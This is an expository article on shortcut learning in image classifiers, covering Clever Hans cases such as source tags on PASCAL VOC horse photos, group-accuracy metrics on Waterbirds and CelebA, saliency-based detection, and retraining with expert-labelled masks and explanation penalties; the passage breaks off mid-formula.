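# Retraining models on expert-labelled shortcut errors: how the corrections work and how well they generalise

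## How a model can be right for the wrong reason

Shortcut learning happens when a machine-learning model solves a task using a cue that merely accompanies the right answer in its training data. In one family of remedies, someone who knows the task marks the cases where the model used such a cue, and developers retrain the model on those marks. A well-documented case of shortcut learning involves photographs of horses.

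PASCAL VOC 2007 is a public collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers use to compare image classifiers, which are models that assign each image to one or more of a fixed set of classes. The collection has twenty classes, including horse, boat and car. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared a deep neural network with an older design, a Fisher vector classifier, on this collection. The Fisher vector classifier turns the local patterns in eight overlapping regions of an image into one long list of numbers and then weighs those numbers. The two classifiers performed almost equally well on horses, with an average precision of 81.60 for the network and 80.45 for the Fisher vector classifier. Average precision is a score out of 100 that is higher when a classifier ranks photographs with horses above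 photographs without them.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then computed saliency maps, which estimate how much each part of an image influenced the prediction. The network's maps were brightest on the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's were brightest on a small tag in the lower left corner that named the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs carried such a tag, and the benchmark's creators had missed it. When the researchers erased the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer detected a horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier detected a horse. These edits are better evidence than the maps because they change only the cue.

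The tag cannot fully explain the score of 80.45, since four in five horse photographs lacked it. Many of the untagged photographs came from riding competitions, and in those the classifier relied on the hurdles. The deep network had its own shortcut for aeroplanes, relying partly on the plain blue strips that preprocessing had added at the edges of those photographs to make them square.

Researchers often call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioners' involuntary movements. When the horse could not see the person asking, it got almost every question wrong.

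### What training rewards

A neural network contains a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters θ. For an input x it outputs a probability for each class. The training loss measures how badly those probabilities fit the labels, and the usual version averages, over n training examples, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class y:

L(θ) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

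Training changes θ in small steps that lower L. Fine-tuning does the same but starts from an already trained network. Lapuschkin and colleagues fine-tuned their deep network from one trained on the much larger ImageNet collection, and they credit that earlier training for their network's reliance on the animals themselves.

The formula doesn't specify which part of x should determine the answer. A core feature is an input feature that the task is about, such as the body of the horse. A spurious cue is one that correlates with the label in the training data but isn't part of what the task is about, such as the source tag. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious cue and works only while that cue accompanies the right answer. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts by how they perform, as rules that do well on standard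 benchmarks but "fail to transfer to more challenging testing conditions". A low loss counts the same whether the model reaches it through the tag or the horse, and *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that training tends to settle on whichever is easier to learn.

Which features are core depends on the model's intended task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives the example of a bird photographed in front of a lake. The lake is a spurious cue if the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds by their bodies, but it is the core feature if the task is to classify habitats, where the bird becomes the distraction. The images could be identical in both cases, so the data alone cannot settle which features are core, and this is the basic argument for involving people. The survey also separates cues that exist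 in the world (waterbirds do spend more time near water) from cues that come from how the data was collected. The horse tag is of the second kind.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that several research communities work on this problem under different names and mostly cite their own members. This makes the literature harder to search.

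### Right and wrong answers, right and wrong reasons

A model's answer can be right or wrong, and so can its reason for that answer, which gives four possible cases. *Aligning Eyes between Humans and Deep Neural Network through Interactive Attention Alignment* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2022) illustrates them with a classifier that labels people in photographs as men or women.

| | Saliency map falls on the person | Saliency map falls on the surroundings |
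|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | The person's own features are highlighted | A bicycle is highlighted instead of the man |
| **Wrong answer** | The man's beard is highlighted, yet the answer is wrong | A horse is highlighted |

A shortcut error is any prediction that rests on a spurious cue, even a correct one, so both cells on the right count. Accuracy is the share of predictions that fall in the two upper cells. It would stay the same if all of a model's correct predictions moved from the upper left cell to the upper right.

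Correcting class labels doesn't fix a model that gives the right answer for the wrong reason, so annotators need a way to reject the reason itself. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) observe in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* that a corrected label can only help when the model's answer was wrong. If a model already gives "horse" a probability of 0.99 for a photograph of a horse, that example adds only about 0.01 to the total loss, so confirming the label leaves training with almost nothing to change.

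A separate test set usually does not expose the problem, because developers tend to split one collection into training, validation and test portions, and the cue, as Delzer and Bender note, then runs through all of them. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, showed the effect under controlled conditions. They pasted small pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds, added a cue, such as a coloured square in the upper left corner, and varied how strongly it was linked to the ten classes. As they strengthened the link, accuracy rose on test images with the same link, which on its own would have suggested that the models were improving, but fell on test images with randomly assigned cues.

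In medicine, such a mistake can hurt people. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) describes skin-image collections in which band-aids appear mostly next to benign lesions, so a model can learn to treat a band-aid as a sign that a lesion is benign. It also describes pneumonia detectors that picked up which hospital system had produced the X-ray, which helped them predict pneumonia only because the disease was more common at some hospitals than at others.

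### Groups, and two ways of averaging

To measure how much a model relies on a known spurious cue, researchers divide the data into groups of examples that share both a class and a value of the cue. The standard illustration is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of one set of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from another, either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, they put about 95% of waterbirds on water and about 95% of landbirds on land. Lee, Payani and Chau (2024) list the resulting group counts in *Effective Guidance for Model Attention with Simple Yes-no Annotations*. The last column below adds the result of classifying images by background alone, with every image that has a water background labelled "waterbird".

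| Group | Training images | Background-only rule |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 100% right |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 0% right |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 100% right |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 0% right |

The background-only rule classifies 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 images correctly, or 95.0%. A model that used the birds themselves and classified 94% of them correctly in every group would score lower. But the background-only rule gets every image wrong in the two minority groups, where the usual pairing of background and class does not hold.

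Two measures show this. Worst-group accuracy is the smallest accuracy A_g on any group g, here 0%. Average group accuracy is the mean of the A_g, with each group counted equally regardless of its size, here (100 + 0 + 100 + 0)/4 = 50%. It is easily confused with the "average accuracy" in Sagawa and colleagues' tables, which weights each group by its share of the training set and is therefore much closer to the misleadingly high 95%.

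Real networks fall somewhere between the background-only rule and a proper recogniser of birds. Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, until it classified every training image correctly, including all 240 exceptions. It reached 97.3% on their weighted average and 60.0% on the worst group. A search through its training mistakes would have turned up nothing, because it made none, and it had probably memorised many of the exceptions. When they stopped training after a single pass through the data, the weighted average was still 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was only 6.7%. Lee and colleagues trained the same kind of network with other settings and got 28.35% on the worst group, with an average group accuracy of 72.08%. Because uncorrected models differ this much, a published gain in worst-group accuracy means little without the starting figure. Some of the dataset's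 original class labels are also wrong, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) includes results on a corrected version.

Biased CelebA contains 20,200 training photographs of celebrities' faces, and the task is to tell whether the person is smiling. Hair colour is the spurious cue. In 10,000 images the person has black hair and is smiling, and in another 10,000 the person has blond hair and is not. Only 100 images show black-haired people not smiling, and only 100 show blond people smiling. A rule based on hair colour alone would score 99% on this training set. The uncorrected network that Lee and colleagues trained on it reached 32.60% accuracy on its worst group and 73.71% on average across groups.

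### Saliency maps

Measuring group accuracies requires already knowing the cue, but saliency maps can help to find it. A saliency map scores every pixel, or every small region, for its estimated influence on one prediction, and software displays the scores as colours over the image. Some methods use the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if the pixel changed slightly. Layer-wise relevance propagation, the method behind the horse maps, starts with the model's output score and passes it backwards through the network. Each neuron receives a share in proportion to what it contributed, and the pixels' shares add up to the original score. Both kinds of map show locations, so they are a poor guide to a cue that covers the whole picture, such as a colour cast from a particular scanner. A few reassuring maps are also not enough to rule out a shortcut. Delzer and Bender point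 out that many inputs do not contain the cue, so the maps for those inputs look fine even if the model uses the cue wherever it occurs. Some researchers therefore use software to sort thousands of maps into clusters.

### The correction loop

Most work on correcting shortcuts with human labels follows a version of the same loop. Developers train a model in the ordinary way and inspect its predictions together with some explanation of them. People then add expert labels, which are human judgements that a given case, image region, internal feature or generated image shows reliance on a spurious cue. The "expert" may be a radiologist or an online crowdworker. The developers retrain the model with these labels and test it on data in which the cue no longer predicts the class.

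Friedrich and colleagues describe the loop as an algorithm. It starts with a set of annotated examples and a pool of unannotated ones. In each round, the program selects examples from the pool and shows a user the model's predictions and explanations. The user returns the correct class and, where necessary, corrects the explanation, for instance by marking the region that should not have mattered. The examples then move into the annotated set, and the developers refit the model, either with an extra term in the loss or with extra training examples that weaken the link between cue and class. The loop ends when the budget runs out or the model is good enough. *Reveal to Revise* (2023) has a stricter rule and repeats the cycle until the search for weaknesses finds none, though an incomplete search can miss some. Pahde and colleagues, who extend that framework, have the program learn an internal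 representation of the cue from the first few labelled cases and use it to find more, which saves the specialists some work.

The most important test is how well a model performs when the shortcut is absent. Friedrich and colleagues trained an uncorrected network on pictures of clothing in which a small square revealed the class. It scored 99.5% on the training images but 58.3% on test images without the squares, whereas a network trained on pictures without the squares scored 89.1% on the test images. The 31-point gap between the two test scores is the accuracy lost to the shortcut, and roughly how much a correction could recover.

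Such a test set is easy to make when the researchers control the cue. Sagawa and colleagues composed their bird images themselves, so they could put half of each kind of bird on water and half on land in the test set. They note that they could not do the same for their other datasets, because they had no way to produce more examples of the rare groups. A hospital that wants to test a corrected X-ray model has to find the unusual cases or edit the cue out of the images it has.

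## What people label, and how far the labels can be trusted

A hospital that wants to correct its X-ray model could ask its radiologists to judge whether the bright area of a saliency map is in the right place, paint over the parts of each image that shouldn't matter, or describe the disease in writing. These tasks take very different amounts of work, and each leaves out some information. Many also depend on the accuracy of the explanation software.

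### Labels on single images

A yes-or-no answer about a saliency map is probably the cheapest label to collect. Lee and colleagues collected such answers from 5,893 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. Their method, CRAYON, retrains a model to keep the maps people approved and avoid the areas highlighted in the maps they rejected. For each Waterbirds training image, a worker saw the photograph, a copy in which the influential regions were more opaque, and a copy with those regions in red. Workers saw both copies because a pilot study had shown that red hid parts of the picture and that the opacity version was hard to read where the influential area was white. The worker then answered the question "Is the strong highlight mainly on the bird?"

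Two workers judged each map. The map was labelled relevant if both said yes and irrelevant if both said no, and the researchers did not use maps on which the workers disagreed to guide the model. If each worker independently misjudged one map in ten, both would be right on 81% of the maps, they would disagree on 18%, and both would be wrong on 1%, so only about 1.2% of the remaining labels would be wrong. Real workers probably make mistakes on the same confusing maps, which would make the true figure higher. The rule also tends to discard maps that highlight parts of both the bird and the background, and those may be the images where the model combines the core feature with the shortcut.

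For the smiling faces in Biased CelebA, workers saw only the opacity version and said whether they could tell if the person was smiling. This test is weaker because a highlight covering both the mouth and the hair would pass, even though hair colour is the spurious cue. The total is roughly 69,000 answers, or about twelve per worker, including some questions about internal features and a third collection, of which the researchers labelled only a tenth.

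An annotator who answers "no" rejects the map without showing where the right evidence is. Masks are more exact because the annotator marks the irrelevant pixels, or the relevant ones, in every image. Lee and colleagues call masks prohibitively costly, though they give no timings. Rectangles are quicker to draw but less precise. A box around the eyes and mouth, for example, also includes the nose and cheeks, where hair often falls. Neither masks nor boxes can isolate a cue that has no separate location in the image, such as the size of the object the model should classify.

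A group label records an image's class and the value of the cue, such as "waterbird, on land". The annotator looks only at the image, so a misleading saliency map can't affect the label. But someone must already know the cue, and the label doesn't show whether the model used it. Cues that vary by degree also need a cut-off. Delzer and Bender divided ovarian follicles, the small structures in which egg cells mature, into "small" and "large", and many of their images were close to the cut-off.

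The follicle example also shows how a counterfactual image can be judged true or false. The model must tell primordial follicles from growing ones, and it should rely on how the granulosa cells are arranged around the egg. Growing follicles also tend to be larger, so the model can use size as a shortcut. In *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023), software alters an image until the model changes its answer, and a "teacher" compares the two versions. The counterfactual is true if the software changed the answer from "growing" to "primordial" by removing granulosa cells. It is false, and exposes the shortcut, if the software only enlarged a primordial follicle until the model answered "growing".

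The teacher does not have to know the cue beforehand, which is an advantage over group labels, but does have to give many verdicts. Delzer and Bender generated four altered versions of every training and validation image, which for a dataset of 1,000 images means 4,000 verdicts. They used a second model, trained on balanced data, as the teacher in place of a human expert, so their results don't show how accurately people would have answered. The later paper *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) likewise allows various kinds of teacher, including people. Whoever the teacher is, the verdicts cover only the changes that the software makes.

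### Labels on internal features

People can also label what a network has learned to detect. A neuron near the network's output often responds to a recognisable feature, and one label for that neuron covers every image in which the feature occurs. In *Salient ImageNet* (2021), workers saw one panel visualising a feature and another describing an ImageNet class. They said whether the feature belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background. Five workers answered each question, and the feature counted as spurious for that class if a majority chose either of the last two options. The study covered the five most important features for each of 232 classes, and workers judged 160 of the 1,160 spurious.

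*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extended the work to all 1,000 classes, for a total of 4,370 core and 630 spurious labels. In 15 classes, all five features were labelled spurious. A follow-up tested whether each feature still highlighted the same visual pattern in a larger set of images. Workers confirmed this for 96.48% of the core features but only 86.83% of the spurious ones, which leaves 83 spurious features unconfirmed. The result is fairly good overall, but a correction would act on the spurious labels, which were confirmed less often.

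Each judgement costs little. For *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021), five annotators each received $0.07 per task to look at six images that strongly activated a feature shared by two classes. At that rate, a thousand tasks would cost $350 in worker payments. One careful person can also review many features. For *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), one machine-learning researcher went through the ten leading components of every ImageNet class, a component being a direction in the network's internal activity, and marked 337 as spurious. A second person checked only those 337 and kept 322, from 233 classes, so this check could remove false alarms but could not find spurious components the first person had missed.

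Labelling features as core or spurious can mislead in two ways. Lee and colleagues asked workers about neurons in a nine-class model and found that a feature can be irrelevant to one class and central to another, so a single label per neuron can be too crude. And if the choice is between main object, separate object and background, a spurious cue on the main object will be labelled core. This happens when a model judges hair colour partly by signs of gender, because those signs are part of the person being classified.

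### When a specialist has to answer

Almost anyone can see that a highlight lies on a bird, or that a hospital tag is not part of a knee. Specialists are needed when the cue and the core feature both look like plausible evidence. For example, a crowdworker might reasonably call a larger follicle a growing one. *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders* (2023) gives another example, from chest X-rays of patients with and without COVID-19. Its method trains a network to compress images into a few numbers, then varies one number at a time and shows a person what changes. One of the numbers turned out to control the position of the chest, because patients with COVID-19 appeared closer to the scanner. A person needs no training to see this change, but needs some knowledge of how hospitals take X-rays to decide that it has no diagnostic value.

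The same paper argues that this final judgement will always need a person. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) disputes the need for human inspection. It maps the relations between concepts inside an image network called a vision transformer, and automatically picks out features that the model relies on but that rarely accompany the class in an unbiased environment. Its examples include the ImageNet classes "freight car" and "hummingbird". This could save a lot of searching, but this definition of a shortcut assumes that someone has settled what an unbiased environment is. It also fits poorly with cues that commonly accompany the class in the world, such as the water behind waterbirds.

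Specialists also disagree about where a finding is. In a benchmark of 520 chest X-ray findings, radiologists marked the most representative point of each finding, and that point fell inside the outline drawn by other radiologists 88.8% of the time. A model trained to match one specialist's marks would therefore learn some of that specialist's idiosyncrasies.

### Labelling whole clusters with SpRAy

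Inspecting thousands of saliency maps one at a time is slow, and people miss things. Lapuschkin and colleagues looked through maps for all twenty classes of their photograph collection without noticing that the deep network used the blue padding around aeroplanes. They then found it with Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar maps so that a person can judge a whole group at once.

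1. The software computes a saliency map for every image of a class, using layer-wise relevance propagation.
2. It shrinks the maps to a common size, which speeds up the comparison and makes it less sensitive to small differences.
3. It measures how alike each pair of maps is. For maps hᵢ and hⱼ, one common choice is sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 for identical maps and approaches 0 as they diverge. The setting σ controls how quickly it falls.
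4. It puts these similarities in a matrix S and computes L = I − D⁻¹S, where I is the identity matrix and D holds the row sums of S on its diagonal. The eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues give each map a short list of coordinates, and similar maps end up close together.
5. It looks for a jump in the sorted eigenvalues. If the maps formed four groups with no similarity between them, exactly four eigenvalues would be zero, so a jump after the fourth suggests four clusters.
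6. A person looks at examples from each cluster and decides whether the strategy is valid. Everything in the cluster can then receive the same label.

The horse photographs gave four clusters: horses with riders, hurdles and other riding equipment, source tags in portrait pictures, and source tags in landscape pictures. Someone could label the two tag clusters in a minute.

Delzer and Bender tried to get group labels this way under harder conditions. Most of their datasets had 1,000 images, and each came in a symmetric version, where every class had a minority group of ten images, and an asymmetric version, where only one class did. They also used the follicle images, which were naturally imbalanced. The table shows what share of the images SpRAy placed in each minority group belonged there, judged by the value of the cue.

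| Task | Spurious cue | Symmetric version | Asymmetric version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square | Background brightness | 100% and 81.8% | 100% |
| Smiling | Opacity of a watermark | 20.0% and 58.3% | No usable labels |
| Blond hair | Gender | No usable labels | No usable labels |
| Breast cancer in tissue (Camelyon17) | Colour cast from the hospital | No usable labels | 81.8% |
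| Follicle stage (one version only) | Follicle size | 76.1% and 63.4% | |

They failed to get usable labels for four of the nine dataset versions. (They name the symmetric smiling set as a failure in the text, but their tables report results for that set and none for the asymmetric one.) In the worst labels they did use, SpRAy assigned 30 smiling-task images to a group that had ten, and only six of the 30 belonged there. The watermark result is surprising because SpRAy's best-known success also involved a mark in the corner, a tag on horse images. But that tag was present in some images and absent from others, whereas every face carried the watermark and only its faintness varied.

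Even the successes took a lot of manual work. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so the researchers plotted the maps in two dimensions and drew the cluster boundaries by hand. They also had to try different layers of the network, because a middle layer worked best for the squares and late layers for the other tasks. They knew which cue they were looking for, and they doubt that someone without that knowledge could have reproduced the results.

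Some of the failures may have been useful discoveries. In the tissue images, SpRAy picked out a black bar that happened to appear in only one class, which a hospital would probably want to know about. In the hair task, it grouped photographs by background colour. Delzer and Bender count both findings as distractions because they had no labels to test them with.

### Cues that nobody suspected

Researchers who publish a striking saliency map often know what to look for. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when the user doesn't know. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the images of a single class in collections of hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. They confirmed that the models relied on this cue by adding it to other images. They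 classed a model as spurious if this switched more than 85% of its predictions to the cue's class, and as normal if the figure stayed below 10% for every cue and class.

The researchers tested three kinds of explanation: saliency maps; training-point ranking, which lists the training images that most influenced a prediction; and TCAV, which measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept the user chooses. They compared saliency maps using a similarity score, where 0.2 to 0.4 is weak resemblance and above 0.75 is high. When the image contained the tag, the spurious models' maps scored 0.47 to 0.88 against an ideal map that highlights only the tag. The methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

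Adebayo and colleagues also compared the saliency maps of spurious and normal models on images without the tag, as someone who had not thought of the tag would see them. Three of the four saliency methods gave similarity scores of 0.32 to 0.42, and the researchers conclude that the maps would not have alerted anyone. By their own scale these scores indicate weak resemblance, so the maps did differ, but a practitioner has no normal model for comparison. False alarms were also common, as the maps of normal models tended to highlight the tag on tagged images.

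The user study is more direct evidence. Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. The researchers told only a randomly chosen group about possible spurious cues. The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, not told | Spurious model, told |
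|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Uninformed users who saw saliency maps or TCAV rated the spurious model a point lower than the normal one, so the explanations helped somewhat. But only people who knew about possible cues and used TCAV gave the spurious model a median rating below 3, the middle of the scale. This can affect any label that starts from an explanation, because an annotator who doesn't recognise the cue will approve the prediction.

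One response is to inspect the training images instead. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a model that had learned to rely on an artificial patch and so made mistakes on images without it. An ordinary saliency map of a misclassified test image couldn't show the patch, because the patch wasn't in that image. The alternative method traces the mistake to influential training images and highlights the pixels that mattered in them, which made the patch visible. A person still has to recognise the patch as spurious.

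### Saliency maps at a new hospital

In medicine, people often expect heatmaps to show doctors when a model is relying on the wrong part of an image. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested a version of this idea in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained two networks, DenseNet-121 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then evaluated 303,768 decisions per network on images from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each decision was about one of twelve findings in one X-ray.

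For every map, they divided the share of the highlighting that fell on the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupied. A score of 1 means the highlighting is as dense on the chest as elsewhere. The score is similar to asking whether the highlight is mainly on the bird, but it is automatic and rather coarse. They then tested how well the score separated correct positive findings from false ones, using a measure that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. They compared its performance with that of the model's confidence, measured as the distance between the model's output and its decision threshold.

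For DenseNet-121, the map score was 0.484 at the NIH, 0.487 at Stanford and 0.618 in Hanoi, while confidence scored 0.646, 0.607 and 0.685. For the transformer, the map score stayed between 0.522 and 0.536. When the researchers added the map score to an error detector tuned at the NIH, the results ruled out a gain of more than 0.011 for either network at any site.

In Hanoi, adding the map score made the DenseNet detector worse by 0.023. At the NIH, more concentrated maps had gone with slightly more errors after adjusting for confidence, so the detector had learned to treat concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, more concentrated maps went with fewer errors. Much of this reversal probably came from a different mix of findings. The researchers also recalibrated the detector with labelled cases from each site, which helped somewhat with missed findings but not with false positives.

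This is strong evidence against treating a map that highlights the chest as a sign that the answer is correct. It is weaker evidence about shortcuts, because a model can produce a false positive without using a spurious cue and can reach a correct answer by using one. A map that highlights the chest may also be highlighting a spurious cue, such as a chest tube. The researchers did not test radiologists, who might notice things in a map that a single score can't capture.

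### Turning written descriptions into masks

One sentence can label many images at once. Users of Clarify type a short description of a model's recurring mistake. In *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (CVPR 2026), Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues have experts describe the classes instead. Their method, LVLM-Aided Visual Alignment, turns each description into masks for single images using a large vision-language model (LVLM), which accepts images and text and answers in text.

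The method first selects the training images on which the classifier is most confident, on the theory that shortcuts are easy to learn and lead to high confidence. In a test with knee X-rays, where hospital tags were the spurious cue, 56% of the selected images had a tag, against 25% of a random sample. For each image, the software computes a saliency map and divides the influential areas into regions, seven in the medical tests. An LVLM called the Critic then receives the image, the regions, the correct class and the expert's description, and explains whether each region is relevant. A second model, the Judge, reduces that explanation to a yes or no. The regions judged irrelevant form the mask, and the developers fine-tune the classifier with a penalty for relying on them.

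Koebler and colleagues used GPT-4o for both roles. In the knee test, 87% of the regions it rejected contained part of a tag, and the classifier's worst-group accuracy rose by 16 percentage points. With GPT-5, the figures were 100% and 20 points. With the cheaper GPT-4o-mini, only 42% of the rejected regions contained part of a tag, yet worst-group accuracy still rose by 9 points. The percentages for rejected regions don't account for tags that the Critic overlooked. Training on equal numbers of examples from each group raised worst-group accuracy more in the knee test, but considerably lowered overall accuracy.

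The researchers also asked 18 people with a background in data science and some familiarity with medical imaging to review a sample. These reviewers agreed with the choice of regions in 88% of cases. That is encouraging for tags and bandages, which are easy to see, but it is weak evidence about cases like the follicles, where a specialist might disagree with everyone else.

A doctor writes a short description of each class, and can give the Judge some examples of good verdicts, instead of judging hundreds of images. Because the description covers what should matter, the doctor doesn't have to suspect the tag. For skin lesions, the Critic could reject everything outside the lesion, including shadows and reflections that no one had mentioned. But a model now gives the verdict on each image, and an omission from the description can affect every image of that class. Koebler and colleagues acknowledge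 that some expertise is hard to put into words because doctors learned it by looking at cases, and that core and spurious features sometimes overlap in an image.

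## Penalising the evidence marked as wrong

Ordinary training cannot use a mask, because the loss depends only on the class label. An explanation penalty is a term added to the loss that grows when the saliency map highlights evidence that someone marked as wrong. Training then has to find parameters that classify the examples correctly and keep the map off the marked areas. Koebler and colleagues fine-tuned their knee classifier with such a penalty. The idea is almost ten years old, and its versions differ mainly in which kind of map they penalise and what people have to mark.

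### The 2017 loss

Many later methods build on the loss that Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez proposed in *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017). For examples n, input values d (in an image, the pixels) and classes k, it is:

L(θ) = −Σₙ log p_θ(yₙ | xₙ) + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d [Aₙd · ∂/∂xₙd Σₖ log p_θ(k | xₙ)]² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The part before λ₁ is the ordinary training loss, summed instead of averaged. The part after λ₂ is a common way to keep the parameters small, which tends to make the model's output vary more smoothly. The explanation penalty is the part in between. The expert label Aₙd is 1 if the annotator marked pixel d of image n as irrelevant, and 0 if not. The derivative next to it is the input gradient, here the gradient of the log probabilities. Multiplying by Aₙd removes every unmarked pixel from the sum, so the penalty is large only when the model is sensitive to marked pixels. An image without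 marks adds nothing to the penalty, so annotators can leave part of a dataset unmarked.

The logarithm matters when the model gives the right answer for the wrong reason. Take a two-class model that gives "horse" the probability p, and suppose brightening a marked pixel in the source tag by one unit raises the log odds of "horse" by w. The gradient of p is p(1 − p)w, which is about 0.01w at p = 0.99, so a penalty on it would barely affect a confident prediction. The gradient of log p + log(1 − p) is (1 − 2p)w. At the same p, this is −0.98w, and its square is about 0.96w². The photograph therefore keeps adding to the penalty as long as the tag contributes to the prediction, even though it adds almost nothing to the ordinary loss. Ross and colleagues report that log probabilities worked best in practice.

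They chose this penalty over a reward for large gradients on the relevant pixels. A good model's gradients should often be small even on those pixels, when an example is far from the decision boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradients should be. The penalty therefore doesn't indicate where the right evidence is unless the annotator marks everything else as wrong.

The penalty's weight, λ₁, is hard to set. Developers normally choose it by accuracy on held-out images, but if those images contain the same spurious cue, this method favours models that use the cue. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty and the ordinary loss are about equal, and found that being off by a factor of ten made little difference. When they set λ₁ much too high, the class labels no longer affected training and the model did no better than guessing.

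Their best-known test is Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a small grey square in a random corner of each image. In the training images, the square's shade was 255 − 25y for the digit y, so every 3 had a square of shade 180, but in the test images the shades were random. A small network scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images. When the researchers marked the squares and added the penalty, test accuracy rose to 96%, the same as the network reached on ordinary digits.

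They also built a set of tiny images that two rules could classify equally well, one based on the colours of the four corners and the other on three pixels in the top row. With ordinary training, the network learned the corner rule every time. Marking the corners as irrelevant switched it to the top-row rule, but this took about 1,000 marked images, or 5% of the dataset. Fifty were enough if every training batch included marked images. With intermediate settings, the correction was partial and the network used a mixture of the two rules.

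These were favourable conditions. Each cue was in a known location and didn't overlap the core feature, and the marks were perfect because the researchers had made the images themselves.

Ross and colleagues also proposed a procedure for cues that nobody has marked. A program trains a model, marks the pixels with the largest gradients as wrong, trains another model with those pixels penalised, and repeats. An expert still has to compare the models and pick the one that bases its predictions on the most sensible features. On Decoy MNIST, a single repetition recovered the ordinary accuracy, although by the last round the network had begun to use the squares again in some cases. If the first model was sound, the program will start by penalising the core features.

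### Leaves and skin lesions

*Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020), by Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, describes a shortcut that nobody had deliberately added to the data. The team recorded discs cut from sugar beet leaves, some healthy and some infected with a fungus that causes leaf spots. The discs lay on agar, a nutrient jelly. The 2,410 samples came from a hyperspectral camera, which records many narrow bands of light, including some beyond the visible range. A network separated infected from healthy leaves with 99% balanced accuracy (the mean of its accuracies on the two classes), even though only about half of the infected samples had visible spots. Saliency maps showed that it was recognising infected samples by the agar, which reflected light differently in the two groups.

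A plant physiologist looked at the maps and decided that the background was never a valid reason for a prediction. With that one rule, the researchers could label the whole dataset by masking everything outside the leaf in each image. They also weighted the classes in the 2017 loss, since infected samples outnumbered healthy ones by almost four to one, and penalised gradients at the network's last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels. Each position in that layer summarises a patch of the image, so the penalty acts on features such as spots and textures.

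| Test images | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original background | 99% | 95% |
| Background set to the average background colour | 81% | 87% |
| Background set to the average colour of whole images | 50% | 82% |

The fall from 99% to 95% is not a major concern, because the original test images contained the agar cue. The corrected model did better on both sets with an altered background, and on one of them the uncorrected model performed no better than chance. But a model that ignored the background would have scored 95% on all three sets. The corrected model lost 8 to 13 points when only the background changed, so it must still have been sensitive to it. This may be because positions over the leaf, which the penalty did not cover, also take in some of the surrounding agar. Schramowski and colleagues also show clean saliency maps, but these are weaker evidence than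 the accuracies because the researchers chose λ₁ by looking at the maps.

The correction did not work properly on ordinary colour images of the same leaves. The researchers tried values of λ₁ from 0.1 to 1,000, but none produced acceptable maps in all five training runs. They explain that the corrected hyperspectral network relied mainly on light outside the visible range, which the colour network did not have. A penalty can discourage a model from using a shortcut, but the model also needs core features that it can use instead.

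The same team also trained a network on five PASCAL VOC classes, including the horse photographs with source tags. After they marked the tags and retrained, the network's maps no longer highlighted the tag, and test accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. The tag could still help classify the test photographs, so there is no way to tell how much of the drop came from losing the shortcut and how much from worse recognition of animals.

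A different approach is to change the measure of influence. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, used contextual decomposition, which splits the network's score for a class into a part β that comes from a chosen group of pixels and a part γ that comes from everything else. It does this by tracking both parts through every layer. Their penalty is:

λ Σᵢ Σ_S |β(xᵢ, S) − tᵢ,S|

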